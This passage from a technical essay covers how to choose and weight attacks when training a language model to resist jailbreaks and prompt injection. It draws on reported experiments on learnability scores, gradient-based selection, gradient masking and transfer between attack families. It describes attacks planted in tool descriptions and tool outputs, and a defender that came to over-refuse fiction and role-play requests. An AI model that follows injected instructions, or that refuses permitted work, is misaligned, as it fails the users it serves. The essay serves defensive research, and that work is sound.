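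Quadrupling the number of responses lengthened each training step only from 220 to 280 seconds in one reported set-up, because generation took a small part of the time. The overhead could be much larger for attacks on software agents, since one attempt may involve many tool calls and a judge model has to evaluate the result. The method hardly helped a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, even though many high-scoring questions remained.

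To reduce computation, Zhang and colleagues first generate four to eight responses per prompt and drop the prompt if all the responses pass or all fail. Only the remaining prompts get the full 24 responses. They report reaching target accuracies 3.3 times faster on average, with individual speedups from 1.1 to 6.1 times. The same notice applies to these figures.

*VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a threshold. It generates 16 responses to each problem and, after the first 20 training steps, keeps a problem only if its variance is at least 80 per cent of the maximum, so 5 to 11 responses must be correct. It also stores high-variance problems and trains the model on them again. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks was 41.8 with plain GRPO, 44.7 with the threshold and 49.4 with the stored problems added. Replay therefore contributed more of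 the gain than selection, as it also did for an 8-billion-parameter model.

All three methods have to generate responses before choosing questions. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small language model, the Selector, to predict from a question's text how much the rewards will vary. It scores eight candidate questions and picks the one with the highest score, but makes one in five picks at random. On a pool of over 3 million problems, the Selector raised the accuracy of five models by 2.7 to 4.3 points over GRPO on the same number of processors.

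Mahrooghi and colleagues compared the Selector with an earlier method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, which predicts the success rate itself and picks questions with predictions close to one half. That method did worse than plain GRPO on four of the five models. Their explanation is that it may predict one half for a question only because it cannot tell whether the question is very easy or very hard. Choosing questions this way repeats the error of computing a family's learnability from its average success rate. In a training run where they tracked both methods, the Selector produced far fewer no-signal groups, although its average reward was further from one half.

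The same could easily happen with attacks. Two role-play prompts may differ by only one sentence, yet one always works and the other never does. A developer who wants to predict learnability from an attack's text should train the predictor on the observed variation in outcomes instead of the success rate.

Some evidence also suggests that the two ends of the scale should be treated differently. *ReNCE* (2026) reports better results from using only problems that the model failed at least half the time but sometimes solved. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) explains that a problem the model rarely solves is moving towards the high-variance range, while one it has nearly mastered has already passed through it. Attacks with *a* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.05 have the same score, 0.0475, but the defender can still improve much more on the first.

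These results all come from mathematics problems, not safety training, and from models of at most 8 billion parameters. The goal was a higher average score, but a safety developer may care more about the worst attack than the average one. Mathematics problems also don't change in response to the model, as attacks can.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from learnability itself. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing a selection rule with one that discards the same proportion of responses at random, because the benefit may come merely from processing fewer responses.

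*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that choosing the prompts also changes what the model is optimising. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which passes every prompt is still optimal under their screening. That is not reassuring if a defender cannot learn to resist every attack, because the selection rule then influences which weaknesses remain.

### A test on attacks

No published study appears to have sampled a defender's training attacks in proportion to *a*(1−*a*). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) came nearest in *AgentSafeEvo*, where they weighted the updates instead of changing which attacks the defender saw. They trained an attacker and a defender together, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker wrote tasks for a tool-using agent, with malicious content in the user's request, the tool descriptions or the data the tools returned. For each response,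 the defender earned +1 for safety and +1 for completing the legitimate part of the task, or −1 for failing at either.

From each starting scenario the attacker wrote several tasks. If σ_i is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, and σ̄ is the average over the tasks from that scenario, the task's weight is

$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|}.$$

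The weights range from 1−λ to 1+λ and average 1 within each scenario. Wang and colleagues multiplied both models' advantages by these weights, then tried weighting only one model's advantages at a time. The first two numeric columns give attack success rates on two benchmarks for tool-using agents, and the last gives accuracy on a planning benchmark without attacks.

| Updates weighted | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench | ALFWorld accuracy |
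|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 22.91% | 32.89% | 36.70% |
| Defender only | 15.52% | 34.92% | 34.25% |
| Attacker only | 14.13% | 28.47% | 29.05% |
| Both models | 17.84% | 31.25% | 43.72% |

Weighting only the defender is closest to a schedule for a fixed pool of attacks. It made attacks succeed much less often on one benchmark but slightly more often on the other, and planning got a little worse. Weighting both models improved every measure, including two not shown here, but the gain on MCP Security Bench was only 1.6 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 over three runs. Weighting only the attacker gave the lowest attack success rates but the worst planning.

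The weights also depend on things other than attacks. If the defender always resists an attack but completes the user's task only half the time, its rewards are 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so the task may get a high weight even though *a* is zero. This could help explain why weighting both models improved general ability so much. Since the weights average 1 within each scenario, they never move training from one scenario to another, which is the purpose of weights on attack families. I think the experiment is a reason to try scheduling attacks by learnability, but not good evidence for any particular rule.

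Wallace and colleagues also rank attacks by their average success over several trials, but they do it to make the final test harder. They train on the weaker half and keep the stronger half for evaluation.

### How many attempts an estimate needs

Eight attempts are enough to find attacks that work about half the time, but they give little information about attacks that rarely work. An attack with *a* = 0.31 still fails eight times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so a developer who sees no successes in eight attempts cannot rule out a success rate of 30 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row.

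Small samples also make learnability look too low. If *k* of G attempts succeed, putting *k*/G into the formula for *a*(1−*a*) underestimates the true value by a fraction 1/G on average, or 12.5 per cent for eight attempts. Jiang and colleagues use the standard correction:

$$\hat v=\frac{k(G-k)}{G(G-1)}.$$

This estimate is too noisy to rank individual attacks finely, but averaging it over a family of attacks reduces the noise. It works with as few as two attempts per attack, where it equals one half if the outcomes differ and zero if they agree. A developer can therefore estimate a family's average learnability by trying each attack twice and halving the share that succeed exactly once. In the earlier example of a family split between attacks that work 2 per cent and 98 per cent of the time, about 3.9 per cent would succeed exactly once, which gives the correct average learnability of about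 0.02.

The extra compute needed to estimate how often an attack succeeds depends on the training method. With GRPO, the developer already generates a group of responses to every attack in the batch, so each training step updates the counts for those attacks with no extra attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on prepared answers doesn't generate responses, so the developer has to run every attempt separately.

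### How long an estimate lasts

Counts of successful attacks go out of date as the defender learns. In one agent-training run described in *Selective Rollout* (2026), the share of no-signal groups fluctuated between 10 and 90 per cent across training iterations and averaged 42 per cent. When Foster and colleagues kept a store of high-scoring questions and refreshed it only periodically, the model overfitted badly.

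Attacks that the defender has mastered probably need less frequent checks. In the tool-use experiments, prompts that the model had answered correctly every time in one or two successive passes through the data usually stayed solved, so the trainer could skip them for a while. Dropping them permanently is riskier, because nobody will notice if the model later gets worse on them. *ReNCE* permanently drops problems that the model solves more than 80 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable in mathematics, but a defender can lose resistance to one attack while it learns to resist another.

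A similar risk applies to harmless requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues left these out of the defender's reinforcement learning because the model already handled them well, with a reward of about 0.8, and they produced almost no gradient. The finished defender refused too many fiction and role-play requests. Leaving out harmless requests may have contributed to this, although the supervised fine-tuning that followed could also be the cause. Keeping a few harmless requests in each batch would have shown the problem during training, and they would have started to produce a gradient as soon as the defender refused some of them.

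### Rare successes and repeated attempts

Learnability is a poor guide to risk when an attacker can try many times. An attack with *a* = 0.01 has a score of 0.0099, about 4 per cent of the maximum. In 100 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

Suppose training could either reduce one attack's success rate from 0.5 to 0.25 or reduce another's from 0.01 to 0.001. Someone with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once with the first attack at either rate, so the first reduction gives almost no protection. The second reduction cuts their chance of succeeding at least once from 63 to about 10 per cent. A schedule based on *a*(1−*a*), where *a* is the success rate, would still put most of its effort into the first.

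The figure of 63 per cent depends on every attempt having the same 1 per cent chance of success. If *a* = 0.01 is an average over many requests, and the attack always works on one request in a hundred and never on the rest, repeating it on the same request achieves nothing. But real attackers can learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues tested the same attacker model with a fixed number of tries, made either independently or in sequence, with the model refining its attack after each response. The sequential approach succeeded in more cases, and its lead grew with the number of tries.

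Strict selection rules make the problem worse. A four-response screen like Zhang and colleagues' would select an attack with *a* = 0.02 only about 8 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues' main threshold would require at least 5 successes in 16 attempts, which would happen only about once in 86,000 groups. The attack would effectively disappear from training even though it has an 87 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

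The usual answer is a floor, a minimum weight that an attack family keeps however low its learnability. The random picks in Mahrooghi and colleagues' method work in much the same way. In their experiment, final accuracy was 44.3 per cent with no random picks, 44.6 per cent with one in five and 42.4 per cent with one in two, compared with 41.0 per cent for plain GRPO. A moderate floor therefore did not reduce accuracy there, though the problems were all mathematical and equally important.

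A floor gives the defender more attempts at a rare attack, but it learns nothing from most of them. Suppose four families each have an average learnability of 0.2, and every attack in a fifth family has *a* = 0.01. Weights proportional to learnability would give the fifth family 1.2 per cent of the training. Out of 10,000 groups of eight responses, it would get about 120, containing roughly ten unsafe responses. With a floor of 5 per cent, it would get 500 groups, or 4,000 responses, of which about 40 would be unsafe.

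The developer can save those 40 unsafe responses and reuse them. Preference training, for instance, can pair each one with a safe response to the same attack, so the defender gets a training signal from every pair. If the attack worked only once in 10,000 attempts, however, the same 4,000 responses would contain no success about two times in three. In those cases, the developer could not tell it from an attack that never works.

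## Measuring difficulty from losses, margins and gradients

Counting successes takes hundreds of attempts when an attack rarely works. The probabilities that the defending model assigns to a response give a finer measure with less computation. Scoring an existing response takes a single forward pass, while generating one of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes about 200 sequential passes, and a judge must then grade it.

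### Loss and margin

The simplest score is the training loss on an attack, −log π_θ(y | x), where y is the safe target response. A high value means the defender gives this response a low probability. Supervised fine-tuning already computes the loss for every example in the batch, and scoring any other example takes one forward pass. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) bases its training weights on losses of this general kind.

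The loss is a flawed measure of difficulty because it depends on one particular wording of the target. Suppose the target is a refusal of 40 tokens and the defender gives each token a probability of 0.9. The whole refusal then has a probability of 1.5 per cent and a loss of 4.2, even if the defender refuses every time in slightly different words. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens makes long and short targets comparable, but the score still depends on the wording.

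A margin compares the right answer with a wrong one. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, could define the margin as

$$\text{PM}(x,y)=p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),$$

where p_y is the probability of the true class and the second term is the probability of its strongest rival. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. A high margin means the image is safe. A margin near zero puts it close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and a negative one means the classifier is already wrong. The cost is again one forward pass.

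A language model has no short list of rival answers, so the nearest equivalent to a classifier's margin is log π_θ(y_safe | x) − log π_θ(y_unsafe | x) for two chosen responses. Computing it takes two forward passes and requires a supplied unsafe response. DPO's margin *m* is this difference measured relative to the reference model, and another version compares embeddings of the responses instead of their probabilities. If the chosen unsafe response has an unlikely wording, the margin will be large even though the defender would readily produce the same content in other words. Using unsafe responses that the defender itself has produced reduces this problem, but none exist for an attack that has never worked.

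### Counting the steps an attack needs

Researchers first tried several of these ideas on image classifiers. An attacker changes every pixel slightly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but the classifier gets it wrong. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixel values in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping each change within a limit ε.

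PGD can stop before it has found the most damaging image. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the first-order stationary condition to measure how much room for improvement is left. For an attacked image x′ made from an original x₀, with ∇ℓ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, it is

$$c(x')=\max_{\lVert z-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle z-x',\nabla\ell(x')\rangle=\varepsilon\lVert\nabla\ell(x')\rVert_1-\langle x'-x_0,\nabla\ell(x')\rangle.$$

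This score estimates how much the loss could still rise if the attacker moved to the best allowed image z. A high value means the attack is poorly optimised, and zero means no small allowed change would raise the loss further. PGD already computes the gradient, so the score takes almost no extra computation. The study found that well-optimised attacks matter late in training, but are unnecessary early on, when they can make the classifier less robust. Its dynamic training therefore requires attacks to be better optimised as training proceeds. A developer training a language model could similarly give the attacker a longer search over time.

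*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, used the attack to score the training image instead. Even large networks failed to fit all their attacked training images, so the method concentrates on images near the decision boundary. It counts the PGD steps κ during which an image keeps its correct label, up to a maximum K, and gives the image the weight

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\bigl(\alpha+5(1-2\kappa/K)\bigr)}{2}.$$

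The constant α shifts the curve. With α = 0 and K = 10, an image that survives three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that survives seven gets 0.02, and one that survives all ten gets about 0.00005. Training then rescales the weights within each batch. All weights can stay equal at first, because step counts mean little before the classifier has learned anything. The scoring adds almost no computation, since adversarial training already runs PGD on every image.

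GAIRAT looked like a clear improvement until other researchers tested it with different attacks. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The table gives the share of attacked test images that a network of moderate size still classified correctly. Training used PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack optimises a different objective, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

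| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| Local reweighting | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

GAIRAT gained 5 points against the attack it had trained on but lost 16 against AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) found a similar weakness in a larger network. GAIRAT's reported accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 53.76 per cent. Multiplying the network's raw output scores by ten before computing the attack's loss reduced accuracy to 43.89 per cent.

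Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the gradient that the attack follows but not the classifier's predictions, because the same class still scores highest. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that GAIRAT's weights had caused gradient masking, in which damaging images still exist nearby but the attack can no longer find them by following the gradient. Running PGD for 200 steps barely lowered the accuracy, which made the defence look sound. The same rescaling weakened the attack against a classifier with plain adversarial training, which had an accuracy of 52.61 per cent under the rescaled attack and a reported 46.73 per cent under ordinary PGD.

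Gao and colleagues point to a second cause. About four fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2, so they had little effect on training. This matters more because different attacks exploit different images. The 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to Carlini–Wagner. Their method sets weights separately for each attacked version of an image and gives every image a minimum total weight. It eliminated the drop in robustness against AutoAttack, but it beat plain adversarial training there by only 0.03 points, well within the variation between runs.

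The step count is also a crude measure. With K = 10 it has only eleven possible values, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that some images with the top score were easy to attack. They also describe an image that ordinary PGD failed to attack in 50 steps because the search stalled at about the 14th. A search with momentum and a better step size succeeded at the 15th. The probabilistic margin avoids both problems because it varies continuously and does not depend on the path of a search.

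A developer who ranks attacks on language models by how many queries a search needs would run the same risks. The ranking depends partly on the search method. If training then neglects requests on which that search makes little progress, another attacker may find them easy to exploit. The developer should therefore check the ranking with a different kind of search before giving any group of requests a very low weight.

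### The size of the gradient

The gradient norm is the length of the parameter change that an example calls for. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define the GraNd score of an example as its average gradient norm over several training runs:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta_t)\rVert_2.$$

Removing an example from a training step provably changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. An example with a small gradient norm therefore has little influence on what the network learns about other examples. A large norm doesn't guarantee a large influence, because the gradients of different examples can cancel.

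GraNd needs a backward pass for every example, and a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward one. The cheaper stand-in, EL2N, needs only the forward pass:

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x;\theta_t)-y\rVert_2.$$

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the first of three classes is correct, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives an error norm of 0.37 and the prediction (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) gives 1.31. The error norm can stand in for the gradient norm because, in a classifier with one layer, the gradient norm is exactly the error norm multiplied by the length of the input. In deep networks, Paul and colleagues found that the approximation was good after a few epochs, or passes through the data.

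Removing the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores did not reduce test accuracy. Removing much more caused a sharp drop, probably because the hardest examples alone no longer covered every kind of image. The scores came from ten training runs, and scores from a single network worked less well. Few developers could train a large defender ten times to rank its attacks, so their scores would be noisier.

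The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this result and traced it to a software bug. The software loaded the most recently saved network parameters instead of those from step 0, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Scores from untrained networks mostly reflected the size of the input and did no better than random selection. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper, and the results for scores from later epochs remained valid.

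In language models, response length distorts gradient norms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *LearnAlign* that longer responses had smaller gradient norms, because the gradient is an average over tokens. When they chose mathematics problems by raw gradient products, the chosen problems had much shorter responses and the resulting model was less accurate. In safety training, a one-line refusal could likewise outrank a long, careful answer to a harder attack.

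### Hard attacks, wrong labels and ambiguous instructions

A large loss or gradient shows that the defender's predictions differ greatly from the target response, but the target may be wrong. Suppose the training data wrongly labels refusal as the correct response to a request for a password that is not confidential. The defender correctly gives answering a high probability, so the example produces a large gradient, and training on it would teach over-refusal.

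An ambiguous instruction can keep producing gradients however long training lasts. For example, a user might ask the defender to handle an email that ends with "please confirm by Friday". Half of the people writing target responses treat the line as an instruction to the assistant, and half treat it as ordinary text. The defender can do no better than give each reading a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, on every such example. Each update moves the defender towards one reading, and the next may move it back.

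Paul and colleagues saw the effect of bad targets in image data. They ranked the images by EL2N score and trained on a window containing 40 per cent of them, moving the window towards higher scores. Accuracy rose until the window reached the very top of the ranking. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and it left out more when 10 per cent of the labels were random. Many of the highest-scoring images had wrong labels, odd angles or unusual backgrounds.

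An example can also produce a large gradient because its style differs from the model's. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured gradient norms on 15,000 harmless instruction examples and fine-tuned two models on different selections of 3,000. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of harmful requests was 2.1 per cent before fine-tuning. It rose to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after training on a random selection and 5.8 per cent after training on examples with gradient norms nearest the median. The three selections ranked in the same order for an 8-billion-parameter model. The high-gradient examples tended to have very short target answers, whereas the models had learned to give long ones.

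If a developer mixes ordinary tasks into adversarial training and ranks them together with the attacks by gradient norm, quiz questions with short answers may displace hard attacks and also weaken the defender's existing safety training.

Reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS, tries to separate examples that are hard from those that nobody could learn. It uses a second model trained on separate, held-out data, with parameters θ_h, and subtracts that model's loss from the defender's:

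$$\text{RHO}(x,y)=L(x,y;\theta)-L(x,y;\theta_h).$$

A high value means the defender does badly on an example that a model can learn to handle from other data. The following losses are invented to show the main cases.

| Example | Defender's loss | Second model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the defender already resists | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard attack with a correct target | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
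| Harmless request wrongly paired with a refusal | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Ambiguous instruction with two equally common targets | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Hard attack of a kind missing from the held-out data | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Ranking by loss alone would put the wrongly labelled request first. Using the difference between the two models' losses puts the learnable hard attack first, but it also ranks the new kind of attack low, among the errors, and a developer may need that attack more than any other. The held-out data therefore has to include every attack family, and new families need a minimum weight until it does. If the same labelling mistake is repeated throughout the held-out data, the second model learns it, and the mislabelled examples look like valuable hard ones.

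The second model has to be trained once, and each example then needs one forward pass through it. The second model's losses stay fixed, so on later passes over the data the score takes little more computation than the ordinary loss.

To protect a model during fine-tuning, *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by the difference in loss between a model whose safety has deteriorated and one trained for usefulness. This score estimates how much a token threatens safety, whereas RHO-LOSS estimates how much a model can still learn from an example. The paper reports a better balance of safety and task performance than methods that keep or discard whole examples.

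### The direction of the gradient

Whether an update helps against other attacks depends on its direction as well as its size. If g_i is the gradient on training example i, one small step on that example changes the parameters by −ηg_i, where η is the learning rate. The loss on another example j then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_j\approx-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j.$$

A positive product means training on i reduces the loss on j. To choose examples for a specific purpose, a developer can replace g_j with g_T, the average gradient on a target set, such as safe responses to held-out attacks.

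Take a model with only two parameters and let g_T = (2, 1). Training example A has the gradient (−3, 4) and example B has (1, 1). The norms are 5 and about 1.4, so a rule based on size would choose A. But

$$g_A\cdot g_T=-6+4=-2,\qquad g_B\cdot g_T=2+1=3.$$

With η = 0.1, a step on A raises the loss on the held-out attacks by about 0.2, while a step on B lowers it by about 0.3. Shortening A's gradient to length 1 gives (−0.6, 0.8). A step with this gradient still raises the held-out loss, by 0.04, because shortening a gradient does not change its direction.

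Bach and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned a model on four ordinary tasks in succession. Harmful requests succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time on average with standard training, 31.2 per cent with limits on gradient size, and 31.1 per cent with random selection of examples. Selecting examples with gradients near the median reduced the rate to 10.2 per cent but required 51 per cent more computation. Large gradients tended to point back towards the parameters the model had before safety training, but the tendency was weak and appeared only in the last layer, so the direction of the gradients may explain only part of the damage.

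LESS, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, ranks examples by how closely their gradients match those of a small target set. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares only their directions. In the example, A scores −0.18 and B scores 0.95.

The choice of target matters as much as the formula. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that LESS can select examples that help with the target but damage the model's general abilities. Suppose the average gradient on harmless requests is (1, −2). Its dot product with B's gradient is −1, so the step on B that helped against held-out attacks also raises the loss on harmless requests by about 0.1. A developer can catch this by also scoring examples against harmless requests and rejecting those that score badly.

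LearnAlign combines direction with learnability. If v_i is the example's *a*(1−*a*) score, the value of a pair of examples is

$$S_{ij}=v_i\,v_j\,\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

The method averages S_ij over every j in the pool and keeps the examples with the highest averages. A high average means that the model sometimes succeeds on the example and that the example's gradient aligns with those of many other learnable examples.

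Li and colleagues tested LearnAlign on mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 selected problems reached 77.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.6 per cent for 1,000 random problems and 77.0 per cent for all 7,473 problems. In a longer experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, selection by learnability alone reached 82.9, 65.0 and 33.4 per cent on three benchmarks, while LearnAlign reached 83.8, 67.8 and 36.9 per cent. Using gradient direction as well as success counts thus improved selection, at least on problems with checkable answers.

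Computing the gradients took the most time. For about 17,000 problems and the 3-billion-parameter model, selection took 8.9 hours on one GPU: 2.0 for preliminary training, 2.7 for generating responses and 4.2 for the gradients. Training on the selected thousand problems took 2.4 hours, compared with 42.3 hours on the full pool. But the shorter run had only 250 steps, and its average score was lower, at 42.4 per cent compared with 44.9 per cent. In the longer experiment, training on the selected problems matched full training on all three mathematics benchmarks only after 2,000 steps.

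Averaging over the whole pool would be a poor choice for attacks. Suppose one family makes up 5 per cent of the pool, and its gradients all point in the same direction, perpendicular to those of the other attacks. If the other 95 per cent also share a single gradient direction and every attack has the same learnability, attacks from the small family score one nineteenth as much as the rest. LearnAlign would discard the family because training on the other attacks does not help with it. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, gives the small family equal weight in the score.

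### Gradient selection on safety data

Recent safety experiments have mostly used gradient direction to remove harmful influences from ordinary training data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 100 examples with no harmful content, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised attack success above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

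Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation needed for this kind of scoring enough to apply it to a full training set. They computed gradients only in the last four blocks of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring 939,343 examples this way took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the fifth of the training data whose gradients most closely matched those of a target set of 43,469 unsafe responses.

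They then fine-tuned models from three families on the remaining data and attacked them with a search that optimises a string of characters for each harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7 to 37 per cent for a Qwen model, from 38 to 30 per cent for a Llama model and from 48 to 41 per cent for an Olmo model. When a judge model read the text and chose the same amount of data to remove, the rates were 47.3, 39 and 46 per cent. The benefit therefore came from which examples they removed, and the judge model did not identify those examples from the text. Performance on ordinary tasks mostly stayed close to that of models trained on all the data.

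The reduction for Qwen is 22 per cent in relative terms, and more than a third of the attacks still worked. The models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, except in one further test at 8 billion. Scores from one small model carried over to other model families in this experiment, but results were less consistent in a separate test on insecure code. In that test, gradient similarity to a model's harmful answers ranked an insecure program above a secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for one model and 60.4 per cent for another, where chance is 50 per cent.

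The same method could select attacks for adversarial training. A developer would use safe responses to held-out attacks as the target set and favour the training attacks with the highest similarity to it. Reddy and colleagues suggest giving more weight to data that promotes safe behaviour, but their experiments only removed data. The held-out attacks would have to be separate from those in the final test, because otherwise the selection would fit the training to the test.

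Gradient scores also become outdated during training. The product g_i · g_T predicts the effect of one small step from the defender's current parameters, and both gradients change as those parameters are updated. Recomputing them for every attack at every step would take more compute than the training, so a developer would more plausibly score a sample of attacks from each family periodically and use the family averages.

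## How resistance to one family carries over to others

Gradient products predict the effect of only one small step, so a developer has to complete a whole training run on one family and measure how it changes resistance to the others. The result affects the schedule, because a family that the defender learns to resist as a side effect needs less training of its own.

### The transfer matrix

Start with one defender and make a separate copy for each attack family. Train copy *i* only on attacks from family *i*, for the same number of steps each time, and then test it against every family. If a_j is the success rate of family *j* before training and a_j^(i) is its success rate against copy *i*, the entries of the transfer matrix are

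$$T_{ij}=a_j-a_j^{(i)}.$$

A positive entry means that training on family *i* made attacks from family *j* succeed less often, and a negative entry means they succeeded more often. The diagonal entries give the effect of training on a family on attacks from that same family.

In this invented example with three families, the table gives attack success rates.

| | Family A | Family B | Family C | Average |
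|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 35% | 41.7% |
| After training on A | 10% | 28% | 36% | 24.7% |
| After training on B | 35% | 5% | 10% | 16.7% |
| After training on C | 57% | 26% | 5% | 29.3% |

Family A has the highest success rate and the highest learnability, 0.24 compared with 0.21 for B and 0.23 for C. Training on A lowers A's success rate by 50 points but barely changes the other two. Training on B lowers each family's success rate by 25 points, so B is the best single family to train on, even though it has the lowest success rate.

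That conclusion assumes that real attackers use the three families equally often. If family *j* makes up a share q_j of the attacks the defender will face, the value of training on family *i* is

$$V_i=\sum_j q_j\,T_{ij}.$$

If real attacks are split equally among the families, V is 17 points for A and 25 for B. If 80 per cent of real attacks come from A and 10 per cent from each of the others, V is 40.1 for A and still 25 for B, so A becomes the better choice.

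The example is deliberately asymmetric. Training on B helps a great deal against A, but training on A barely helps against B. The gradient product g_A · g_B cannot represent this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. Measured matrices can be asymmetric because training takes many steps and because equal changes in loss can produce very different changes in success rate.

A full matrix for ten families takes ten training runs and a hundred measurements. With 200 attempts per measurement, the total is 20,000 attempts, and each entry can still have a standard error of about 5 points. The rise from 35 to 36 per cent in the example would be indistinguishable from no change. The matrix also needs a column for harmless requests, because otherwise a defender that refuses everything would appear to show perfect transfer.

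### Conflicts between attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first studied transfer between kinds of attack on image classifiers, with discouraging results. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resistance to one kind of attack can rule out resistance to another. They compared spread-out noise, which changes every input feature slightly, with concentrated noise, which limits the total change and can therefore alter one feature a lot.

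In their simple model, every input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98 per cent of the time.

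Spread-out noise of 0.04 per feature barely affects a classifier that uses the strong feature, but concentrated noise with a total budget of 2 defeats it by turning that feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that uses the sum has the opposite weakness, because concentrated noise moves the sum by at most 2, while spread-out noise moves it by 400, from an average of 200 to −200.

Combining the features in a different way does not help. If the label is +1 and the attacker uses spread-out noise, the strong feature still indicates +1 but the weak ones look like a −1 input. If the label is −1 and the attacker uses concentrated noise, the strong feature flips to +1 and the weak ones still look like −1. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore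 at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on spread-out noise kept 71.0 per cent accuracy against that noise but only about 19 per cent against concentrated noise. A network trained on concentrated noise kept 66.2 per cent against that noise and 53.4 per cent against spread-out noise. As in the three-family example, one kind of attack, here concentrated noise, was clearly better to train on because it protected against both.

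Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network on whichever attack was stronger for each image. It was 61.1 per cent accurate against an attacker who could choose the stronger attack for each image. A network that matched both specialised networks could have reached at most 66.2 per cent. Across their experiments, networks trained to resist several kinds of attack were usually 5 to 10 points less accurate than specialised networks. The exception was a set of handwritten digits with three kinds of noise, where gradient masking helped bring the combined accuracy down to about 50 per cent.

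Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks, made from five types at several strengths. Training on strong elastic attacks, which warp the picture, improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against the other four types. They also showed that comparing attacks over mismatched ranges of strength makes some types look more powerful than they are. For language models, the number of attempts or queries allowed per attack is a similar setting, so a fair matrix has to keep it comparable across families.

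Defences against different jailbreaks may conflict less than defences against the attacks in the proof, where each attack destroys the evidence a defender needs to resist the other. A jailbreak has to leave the harmful request recoverable, or the model could not answer it, so a defender that recognises the request under one disguise might recognise it under others.

### Attack styles and harmful topics

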